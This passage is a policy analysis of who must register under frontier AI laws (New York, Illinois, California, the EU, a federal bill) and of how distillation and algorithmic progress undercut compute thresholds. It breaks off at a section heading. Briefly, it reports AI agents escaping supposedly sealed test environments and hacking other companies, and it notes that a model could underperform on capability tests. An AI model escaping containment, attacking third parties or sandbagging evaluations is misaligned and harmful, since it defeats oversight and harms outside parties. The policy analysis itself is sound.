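# Who must register: setting thresholds when an AI capability is cheap to copy

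## Registration thresholds and why cheap copying weakens them

On November 10, 2026, New York opened a register for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to file, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires them to register. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), runs the register.

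Registration here means telling an authority who you are and what you do. A law that requires it must say who has to register, and usually does so with a threshold, an amount or condition that triggers the duty. New York's threshold covers a company that has trained an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. A threshold like this rests on the assumption that anyone who does the thing that matters will have to do a lot of something an official can measure. AI weakens that assumption because a capability that was very expensive for one company to create may cost the next company very little to copy.

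### What a register is for

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that the public could not tell who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI, and proposed registration as the first step towards finding out. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) developed the proposal in detail in *AI Model Registries*. Governments already keep registers of food plants, drug makers, chemical suppliers, products containing nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For AI, McKernon and colleagues wrote, officials depended on what developers volunteered.

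An authority needs to know who is active and whom to contact. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each developer to provide three contacts and to list every name it trades under, its offices in the state and its main owners. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the facts change. The office that receives the filings then publishes the list of developers without the contact details.

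Enforcement depends on the same dull particulars. McKernon and colleagues point to ordinary company registration, in which a company names an agent who can accept court papers. Without such an agent a lawsuit has nowhere to start. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes the larger claim that registration belongs to the machinery a state needs in order to make and apply rules at all. (She is also a co-author of the two earlier proposals, so the three works are closer to one voice than to three.)

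Unlike a registry, a licensing authority decides who may take up an activity and can later withdraw its permission. New York's text requires registration, not a licence, although no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without a current filing. The developer does not need the office's approval. It meets the duty by filing a complete and truthful statement and paying its share of the office's costs. McKernon and colleagues wanted registration to work without approval because methods for testing AI were immature in 2024, and a licence would have forced companies to meet standards whose effects nobody understood well.

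Registration is due before anything goes wrong, whereas an incident report follows an event. A developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it concludes, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that one has happened. Every developer whose model passes the computing threshold must report incidents, but only those above the revenue threshold must also register. DIGIT could therefore first hear from a smaller developer through an incident report.

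The penalty for staying off the register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to hand over a document the Act requires. McKernon and colleagues preferred fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. They also wanted businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is on the register, so that an unregistered developer would lose sales.

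### The parts of a threshold

Anyone writing a threshold must settle five things. The trigger is what the threshold measures, such as tonnes, dollars, arithmetic operations or a kind of conduct. The number is the amount at which the duty begins. The drafter must also decide whose amount counts (a person's, a company's, a laboratory site's or a single model's) and over what period. Finally, the aggregation rule determines which separate amounts to add together before comparing the total with the number. REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, is a simple example. Its trigger is the quantity of a substance that a company makes or imports, its number is one tonne and its period is a year.

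The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* combines two thresholds in its definitions. One applies to the computing used for a model over its whole history, and the other to the developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year. A developer must include the revenue of its affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls it, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

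Small changes to any of these parts move companies on or off the register. Three sister companies with revenue of $200 million each pass the $500 million threshold only if their revenue is combined. A developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 stays off the register for all of 2027, because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year.

The choice of whom or what to measure is the most contested of the five. McKernon and colleagues proposed a register of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Covering the company avoids disputes over which version of which model has crossed a line. An important drawback here is that the law would not cover a small firm that obtains a powerful model cheaply.

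### Five terms from AI development

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the model gives useful answers, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, regardless of the speed or price of the machines. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, without sleeping, they would need about 400 million years to complete 10^26 operations.

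Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training because it builds on what the model has already learned, much as a nurse with twenty years of experience who changes hospitals may need only a fortnight to learn the new procedures.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires some of the old one's abilities. The developer needs enough of the old model's outputs, but does not need its weights and does not have to repeat its training.

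Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run or modify these models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Rented compute is computing power that a developer pays to use on another company's machines. The developer connects over the internet, so the machines can be in a different country.

### How a developer stays below the line

A registration threshold set in training operations may most often weaken without any evasion, because the capability that worries the drafter comes to take fewer operations to train. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year, so anyone who builds it must cross New York's threshold of 10^26. If better training methods reduce that to 5 × 10^25 next year, a company can openly and lawfully build the same capability with half the threshold amount and never register. Cheaper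 machines have the opposite effect on this kind of threshold. They don't change the number of operations needed, but they let more companies afford 10^26 of them, so the register grows. If the threshold were set in dollars of training cost instead, better methods and cheaper machines would both push companies below it.

Splitting an activity into smaller parts to stay under a threshold is an older and better-known tactic, which lawyers call structuring. The textbook case is a bank customer who makes several cash deposits, each just below the amount the bank must report. A developer could similarly spread revenue over several companies, or training over several stages. Aggregation rules address this by counting the parts together. New York adds up affiliates' revenue, counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, and defines a "person" broadly enough to include a group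 of persons acting in concert. Such rules work only as far as the authority can see the connection between the parts. That connection is easier to see when two companies have a common owner, which corporate records can show, than when they have only an informal understanding.

Copying is harder to deal with because there is no divided compute to add up. Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and registers. Another distils much of that model's skill into its own model using 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold. The second developer has not split up or hidden any of its compute. If it is a young company, its revenue is small too, so neither of New York's triggers applies to it. The state's legislators saw this problem. The version of the Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which the law firm Cozen O'Connor summarised in *New York's RAISE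 Act*, also covered distilled models whose computing cost passed $5 million. The definitions that have since replaced that text contain no distillation clause.

Finally, the activity can move abroad. An authority can compel only people within its reach, and a developer that rents machines in another country may leave no physical trace at home. Who must register then depends on how the law ties the activity to the territory. New York's Act applies to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a company that trains its model overseas and sells it to New Yorkers still has to register. Proving how much computing the company used is harder, because the owner of the machines holds those records, and a foreign owner may have no duty to show them to New York.

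A developer could combine these, for example by renting machines in one country and distilling a model that somebody else built in another. Each step would make the other harder to detect.

### Missing those who matter, registering those who do not

Legal writers call a rule under-inclusive if its threshold is so high that it misses actors who matter, and over-inclusive if its threshold is so low that it registers many who do not. McKernon and colleagues had two conflicting aims. They wanted to register every model with a potential for significant harm, but did not want to "bloat the registry with thousands of low-risk AI models".

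When a register misses an important developer, the authority has no one to call in an emergency and may wrongly assume that its list is complete. Registering too many developers wastes the time of small firms, which fill in forms that tell nobody anything useful, and of the officials who read them. DIGIT could not read thousands of them. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on September 21, 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), seven weeks before the register opened. McKernon and colleagues add that reporting duties can become heavy enough to deter companies from complying at all.

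How to weigh the two errors against each other depends mostly on how much registration demands of a company. If a filing takes an afternoon, a few hundred unnecessary registrations do little harm, and the drafter can set the threshold low. New York has attached much heavier duties to the filing. Companies that must register must also publish a safety framework, pay for the office, and submit regular summaries of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models (every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule). A low threshold would therefore place a heavy burden on companies that did not need to be included. The obvious alternative is to separate registration from the heavier duties and give it a lower threshold, so that the smaller developers who already owe incident reports would at least be on file.

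Companies have reason to distrust that offer, because light registers may not stay light. McKernon and colleagues insist that their register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They also list measures a register could later support, including licensing, audits, limits on access to powerful models and mandatory off switches. Both statements can be true, but a small developer who reads the list could reasonably prefer to stay below the threshold.

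Cheap copying makes both errors worse. McKernon and colleagues advised setting the threshold just above the most capable models of the day, so that the register would cover the next generation and leave out existing models. They assumed, in September 2024, that existing models had not yet caused major harm. By September 2026, Spangler was reporting several cases in which developers' AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If existing models are dangerous, so are their copies, and a copy of last year's model will always fall below a threshold that follows the newest one.

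Lowering the threshold, the natural response to copying, can register many firms that have no dangerous capability. Suppose, for illustration, that five large developers each use more than 10^26 operations, and two thousand small firms that adapt models for clinics, law offices and shops each use about 10^24. While only the five can produce a dangerous model, any threshold in the wide space between the two groups registers the right companies. Then one of the small firms distils a dangerous skill, also using about 10^24 operations. A threshold of 10^26 registers the five large developers but misses that firm. A threshold just under 10^24 registers all 2,005 companies, including 1,999 that don't need to be there. No threshold in between does better, because the firm with the dangerous skill uses about as much compute as the other small firms.

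## Who must register under current AI laws

New York and Illinois will each start a register of AI developers on January 1, 2027. California also has a law on frontier models, which the statutes define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's law requires developers to publish documents and report incidents but does not create a register. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found filing programmes in only two of the three state laws, New York's and Illinois's. A bill in Congress would add a federal register, and the European Union requires a notice for each model above a much lower threshold.

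### New York's definitions, clause by clause

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite moved the Act close to California's law and dropped the clause on distilled models, so summaries of the December version are out of date.

The definitions that the New York State Senate now publishes nest inside one another, and the broadest is "foundation model", which means a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A system that only designs proteins falls outside the Act, however much computing its developer used.

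A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training passes 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) and any other material modification. If a lab trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, though neither stage does alone.

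A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. The developer's own computing therefore matters as well as the model's total. Because intended use counts, a lab is covered from the day it starts a training run that it expects to pass 10^26 operations. Officials will find this definition awkward to apply if the lab denies that it ever planned to use that much computing.

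Because the definition depends on training, a company that buys a finished frontier model and runs it is not a frontier developer unless it has also trained one. The registration section requires a registered developer to renew its filing whenever ownership of the model changes. Oddly, the seller would then have to update its form, while the buyer might have nothing to file.

Only a *large* frontier developer must register, meaning one that also passes the $500 million revenue test. The Act does not define gross revenue or limit it to income from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would qualify on its grocery sales. Money from investors is not normally revenue, so a lab that has raised billions but sold nothing has no revenue. Affiliate status depends on "control", which the Act also leaves undefined. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a shareholder with 30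 percent of a lab and a seat on its board controls it.

New York's definition of a person ends with "group of persons acting in concert". The state could cite this phrase against developers who divide a training run among themselves, but the Act has no rules for applying it.

Deploying a model partly in New York is enough to bring it under the Act. Deploying means making the model available to a third party to use, copy, modify or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

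Finally, the Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. Few universities could pay for 10^26 operations today, but one that did would need the exemption, because tuition and hospital income take many large universities past $500 million a year. The exemption does not cover commercial work at a New York university, or a Massachusetts university that offers its model in New York.

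### What a registered developer files

New York's form is mostly about ownership. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. A developer listed on a stock exchange must name only owners of 50 percent or more, and it usually has none. A lab that goes public can therefore go from naming many investors to naming none.

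The required contents do not include the names of the developer's models, the computing it used, where it trained them, or its revenue. The office may ask for more and can make rules. Unless it adds to the requirements, the register will show who the large developers are and who owns them, but it will not help officials check whether another company should be on it. Developers already on the list may help with that, because they share the office's running costs and so each has a small financial interest in seeing an unregistered rival added.

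The penalty of $1,000 a day applies both to a missing form and to false information that a developer fails to correct. The office must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing it, and can add any share of the running costs that the company owes. The clause applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but the Act never defines that term. A court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

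### Illinois, California and the European Union

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies New York's registration section almost word for word, including the undefined term "large frontier model". The computing and revenue thresholds, penalty, public list and ownership questions are the same. Developers file with the state's emergency management agency and must renew every year instead of every two. A company that qualifies in both states will file nearly identical forms in each and pay a share of both offices' costs.

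In Illinois, a large developer must register from January 1, 2027, but does not have to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until January 1, 2028. The state will therefore know which large developers it is regulating before these more expensive obligations start.

Illinois has no exemption for universities, so a private university there that trained a frontier model would have to register if its total income passed $500 million. The state also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

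One difference in wording between the New York and Illinois laws could matter more than any of these. New York requires that the *person* "has used, or intends to use" enough computing. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, which may mean only the developer's own computing or all the computing that went into the model. The Illinois legislature may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but the change makes it less clear whether the law covers a firm that adapts somebody else's frontier model.

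California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines the model, developer, affiliates and revenue the same way New York does. Its definitions do not include "person", so it has no equivalent of New York's phrase about groups acting in concert. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. California gives developers 15 days to report safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A large developer in California therefore publishes much the same documents as one in New York, but does not have to file a form naming its owners and contacts.

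The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bases its notification requirement on the model, regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds and can change the threshold, so a drafter who wants to borrow it should check the current figure.

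### The federal bill

Congress also has a proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, described it as aimed at a "handful of companies".

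The bill keeps the line of 10^26 operations but changes the test for a large developer. Together with its affiliates, the developer must have had gross revenue above $50 million *and* spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats these costs in its accounts. The revenue figure is lower than it looks, because it is a total for three years, or about $17 million a year. A higher tier, for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, adds continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. (Officials could raise all these numbers later, but not lower them.)

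Under the bill, a large developer would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The form would have the same contents as New York's, registration would be renewed every year, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day. The bill would test revenue and spending on the first day of every month, whereas New York waits until the calendar year ends. Once the Act had been in force for a year, a company whose sales rose sharply in February would have 90 days to register after first meeting the bill's tests.

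In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which had no register. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft also lacked the state filing programmes and applied the $50 million revenue floor to every frontier developer, so a lab without sales would have had no obligations, not even incident reporting. The July bill applied the floor only to the large tier and added the register.

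The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The list of barred subjects doesn't include registration, so the two states could argue that their registers survive. Developers who didn't want to file three times would presumably argue that registration is a form of transparency and is therefore barred.

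The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 24 that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking a September markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it forward. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

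### Six example firms

The differences in wording are easier to judge on particular companies. Here are six invented ones:

- **A** is a lab that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year.
- **B** is a lab that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $1.5 billion on AI in the past three years and has no revenue.
- **C** distilled its model from another developer's, using 3 × 10^24 operations, and earns $600 million a year.
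- **D** is a fine-tuning firm. It added 10^25 operations to an open-weight model that another developer had trained with 2 × 10^26, and it earns $20 million a year.
- **E** is three separately owned firms that trained one model under one contract. Each contributed 4 × 10^25 operations, and each earns $200 million a year.
- **F** is a foreign developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations on machines rented in a third country. It sells to New Yorkers and earns $800 million a year.

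We assume that A to E do business in every place compared. "Reports" means incident reports and the transparency reports due when a developer releases a model.

| Firm | New York | Illinois | California (no register) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Registers | Registers | Framework and reports | Registers if it has spent $1 billion | Notifies |
| B | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only | Notifies |
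| C | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless designated |
| D | Does not register; probably no reports | Does not register; reports unclear | Probably nothing | Does not register; reports unclear | Depends on a separate rule for modified models |
| E | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear who reports | Probably does not register | Notifies |
| F | Registers | Registers if it sells there | Framework and reports if it sells there | Registers if it has spent $1 billion | Notifies if it sells there |

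A is the kind of company all these drafters had in mind. New York's law covers F, at least on paper, even though F has no machines or offices in the state, because selling access to New Yorkers counts as deployment. The bill would also cover F because of its sales, since it applies to any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". C earns more than New York's revenue threshold, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the computing threshold, and C used only 3 percent of that amount of computing.

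### Why B stays off both registers

B has used twice the computing threshold for a frontier developer. In New York, it must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to register because it has no revenue.

The federal bill would not require B to register, even though its sponsors tied the upper tiers to spending and B has spent 50% more than the bill requires. A developer must also meet a revenue test, which B fails. That test seems unnecessary for protecting small firms, because no small business spends $1 billion on AI in three years, so the spending test already excludes them. The revenue test removes only developers that have spent at least $1 billion and sold almost nothing, such as a well-funded lab before its first product. Deleting it from the large tier would put B on the register without adding any small firms.

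B would not stay off the federal register for long after it began selling. Sales of $1.4 million a month would total more than $50 million within three years, and a successful product would reach that total in weeks. In New York, B would need $500 million in sales in one calendar year before it had to register. The gap in registration therefore falls mostly before release, when outsiders know least about what a lab has built.

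A rich parent company would change B's position in New York, where affiliates' revenue counts, but it might not under the bill. The three states count control exercised "directly or indirectly", whereas the bill's definition of an affiliate covers only control through an intermediary. Taken literally, the bill would count the revenue of B's grandparent company but not that of a parent that owned B outright. This is surely a drafting slip, and Congress could fix it with one word.

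### Where the text is unclear: D and E

D's model is probably a frontier model everywhere in the United States, because the definitions add fine-tuning to the original training run, for a total of 2.1 × 10^26 operations. To be a frontier *developer* in New York and California, however, D must itself have used enough computing, and it used a tenth of the threshold. An official could argue that D inherits the first developer's 2 × 10^26 operations because the rule for counting a model's operations includes the original run, but that is a strained reading of "the person has used".

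The official's argument is stronger in Illinois, because the text there omits the words about the person's own use. D did some training on a model that, taken as a whole, passes the threshold. The federal bill has the same weakness, because it covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold without making clear whose computing counts.

D does not have to register under any of these rules, because its revenue is far too small for the state laws and its AI spending is far below $1 billion. At $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years, its revenue would pass the bill's revenue test. It is unclear whether D owes reports. If a company with $1 billion in annual sales bought D, the buyer's revenue would count as D's, and whether D had to register in Illinois would depend only on the unclear phrase. The buyer's lawyers would have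 to advise on that phrase without any case law.

E is harder because no single firm supplied more than a third of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train its model. If New York treats each firm as a separate person, none has used enough computing to have to file. The state would answer that three firms training one model under one contract are a group of persons acting in concert, and that the group is a single person that used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The contract is very strong evidence that the firms acted in concert.

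Officials would then have to work out the group's revenue, and the Act has no rule for doing so. The three firms' combined sales are $600 million, which is enough to require registration. But the Act combines the revenue of affiliates, and these firms are not affiliates because none controls another. The group itself may have earned nothing. The Act also doesn't specify which firm must sign the form, or which owes $1,000 a day if nobody signs it.

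A judge might instead ask who ran the training. If one firm directed the whole run on machines lent by the other two, that firm arguably "used" all the computing, just as a developer uses machines it rents. It would be a frontier developer with $200 million in revenue, so it would have to file reports but not register.

Illinois defines a person the same way, so it has the same problem. The bill refers to an "entity" but does not define the word. Three companies joined only by a contract are probably not one entity, so the concerted-action argument would be weaker in a federal court than in New York.

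The firms could remove much of the doubt by forming a joint company to do the training. New York's definition of "person" includes joint ventures, and the company would clearly have used all the computing. But with three equal owners, probably none would control it, so their revenue would not count as its own. If it had no sales, it would, like B, have a frontier model and no duty to register.

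## Choosing what to measure and where to set the number

New York counts a developer's computing and revenue, and the federal bill also counts spending. Other options are what a model can do and how many people use it. For a register, the measure should get developers to file early, ideally before the model exists, and it must let the office prove later that a company should have filed.

| Trigger | Who can observe it | When | How a firm can manage it | Wrongly includes | Wrongly omits |
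|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and the owner of the machines | Before training, as an estimate | Leave work out of the count, or stop just short | Large models that turn out harmless | Efficient or copied models |
| Demonstrated capability | Whoever tests the model | During or after training | Test little, or have the model underperform | Few, if the tests are good | Models nobody tested well |
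| Development spending | The developer and its accountants | Before, as a budget | Spread costs over several companies | Heavy spenders on harmless projects | Cheap copies |
| Revenue | The developer and the tax authority | After sales begin | Delay sales, or book them elsewhere | Firms that are rich for other reasons | Labs with no product yet |
| Number of users | The developer, unless it releases the weights | After release | Sell through other firms | Popular but harmless products | Models a lab uses only internally |

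Revenue and user numbers come too late for a register to rely on. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses this as one of several secondary criteria. A developer can count the accounts on its own service, but not the people running a copy of its weights on their own machines.

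Capability is the measure closest to the harm the law is meant to prevent. A capability threshold could, for example, require anyone who has a model that can help someone break into a power company's network to register. But a developer learns what a model can do only while training it or afterwards. A test that finds nothing also proves little, since a slightly different prompt may bring out an ability the testers missed. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer who must register on finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

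Testing has improved since 2024, at least for released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now ranks models' cyber abilities on a common scale. According to its *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. An office could use such a score to add a model's developer to the register, but only after the model's release.

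### The case for counting operations

Compute is the only trigger in the table that officials could check in advance against somebody else's records. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year. Newer chips are much faster, but a great many are still needed, and the company that owns them knows who used them and for how long.

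Training compute is also some indication of risk. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows, a relationship described by scaling laws. A developer that cuts its compute sharply to avoid a rule will usually end up with a weaker, less worrying model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms.

Heim and Koessler wanted officials to use compute as a first filter that triggers notification and a closer look. Officials would then use more detailed evidence, such as capability tests, to decide which safety measures a developer must take. A register needs little more than the first filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) describes a separate legal category for the most advanced models as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed.

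The same threshold may not suit every kind of model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set it at 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure about the lower figure because specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a compute threshold could cover many laboratories, and because data quality matters much more to these tools' capabilities.

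### What happened after 2024

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about how such thresholds can be used. A first filter can be crude if a more precise assessment follows. That is a fair answer for the models the filter catches, but the models it misses don't get that assessment.

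The objection grew stronger in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The gains came from reinforcement learning rather than a bigger initial training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better with more time to think, so part of their ability comes from computing done after training, which a training threshold does not count.

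In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, because later training usually added around 1 percent. By mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to rise. New York's statute includes later training in its count, so it captures this increase.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a harder case. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis from September 2025 which found that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into further training of a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, one of the best-known models of 2025 was below New York's threshold. (It may not be. Estimates made from test scores, as many of these are, miss by a factor of 2.2 on average.)

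Caputo (2025) argued that compute-based rules suited a period in which developers improved models mainly through ever larger initial training runs, and that this period was ending. It has not ended that clearly: Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A compute threshold still identifies the biggest developers, but it has become worse at identifying strong models made by anyone else.

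### Two honest engineers, two totals

Even for a single model, the number of operations depends on what the developer counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, a run that failed and had to restart, or an experimental technique that added nothing. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the run that produces its model, 1.5 × 10^25 on a branch it abandoned, and 10^25 on having another model write training text. Its total is 8 × 10^25 if it counts only the first of these and 1.05 × 10^26 if it counts all three, and only the second figure passes New York's threshold.

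*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting repeated computations and discarded branches, because developers could otherwise game a rule by omitting substantial parts of their work. New York's Act mentions the original run and later modifications but leaves unclear whether abandoned branches count. A drafter should settle this in a sentence, because two states with different rules could disagree about whether the same model is covered.

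### Covering the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this by applying the threshold to the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would also consider counting only spending on computing.

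One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models draws on a comparison with banking and medicine. A regulator can approve drugs one at a time because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when something changes at the manufacturer. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI developer is more like the bank because it runs its service continuously and keeps changing it. Some of its risks, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, are not tied to any particular model. The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and legislators find it easier to follow.

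One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such companies as one, for example with the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This is convincing for companies that spend many billions, but less so for one that spends $1.1 billion and disagrees in good faith with the office about which salaries count as AI research.

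The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms far behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary, and they say they "do not have any very good answer" to how to regulate everyone else. When they wrote in July 2025, this was a future possibility, but open-weight models are now about half a year behind the leaders in cyber ability, so a drafter cannot leave the problem for later.

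A threshold set as a fixed sum of money also goes out of date. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money went to running models for customers rather than to research, but a threshold that looked high in 2023 would now exclude very few of the leaders' serious competitors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a mixture, in which training one large model triggers duties that cover the whole company. New York's Act already works roughly like this. How the tests are joined matters as much as the numbers. New York and the federal bill use "and", so each added test can only remove companies. If the bill covered developers that passed *either* the compute test *or* the spending test, firm B, the lab with $1.5 billion in spending and no revenue, would have to register. Revenue can't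 be an alternative test, because every large supermarket would then have to register.

### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years. How quickly a threshold becomes outdated depends on *g*, and estimates of *g* vary widely.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, looks only at developers catching up with a level others have already reached, which is the case that matters most for copying. It estimates 16 or 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data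 are averaged, compared with about 3 times a year in older work on 2012 to 2023.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^26 capability needs 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Older work, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year | 10^24 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16× | 10 months | 4 × 10^23 |
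| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60× | 7 months | 3 × 10^22 |

All of these estimates are uncertain. A common method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and draw a line through them over time. The line is often based on only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that one implied the compute needed falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Developers rarely publish their compute, and some train their models to do well on the tests. Ho cites a criticism that one of his own earlier estimates could be nine times too fast. Even at the low end of his range, though, a capability that takes as much compute as New York's threshold would take a tenth as much a little over three years later.

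Hardware prices move more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the chips for a given amount of training cost a tenth as much after 5.8 years. Both trends affect a threshold set in dollars. On Ho's best guess, a capability that takes $100 million of computing today would take about $6.7 million a year from now. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of test performance has also been falling, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

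### How many models cross the line

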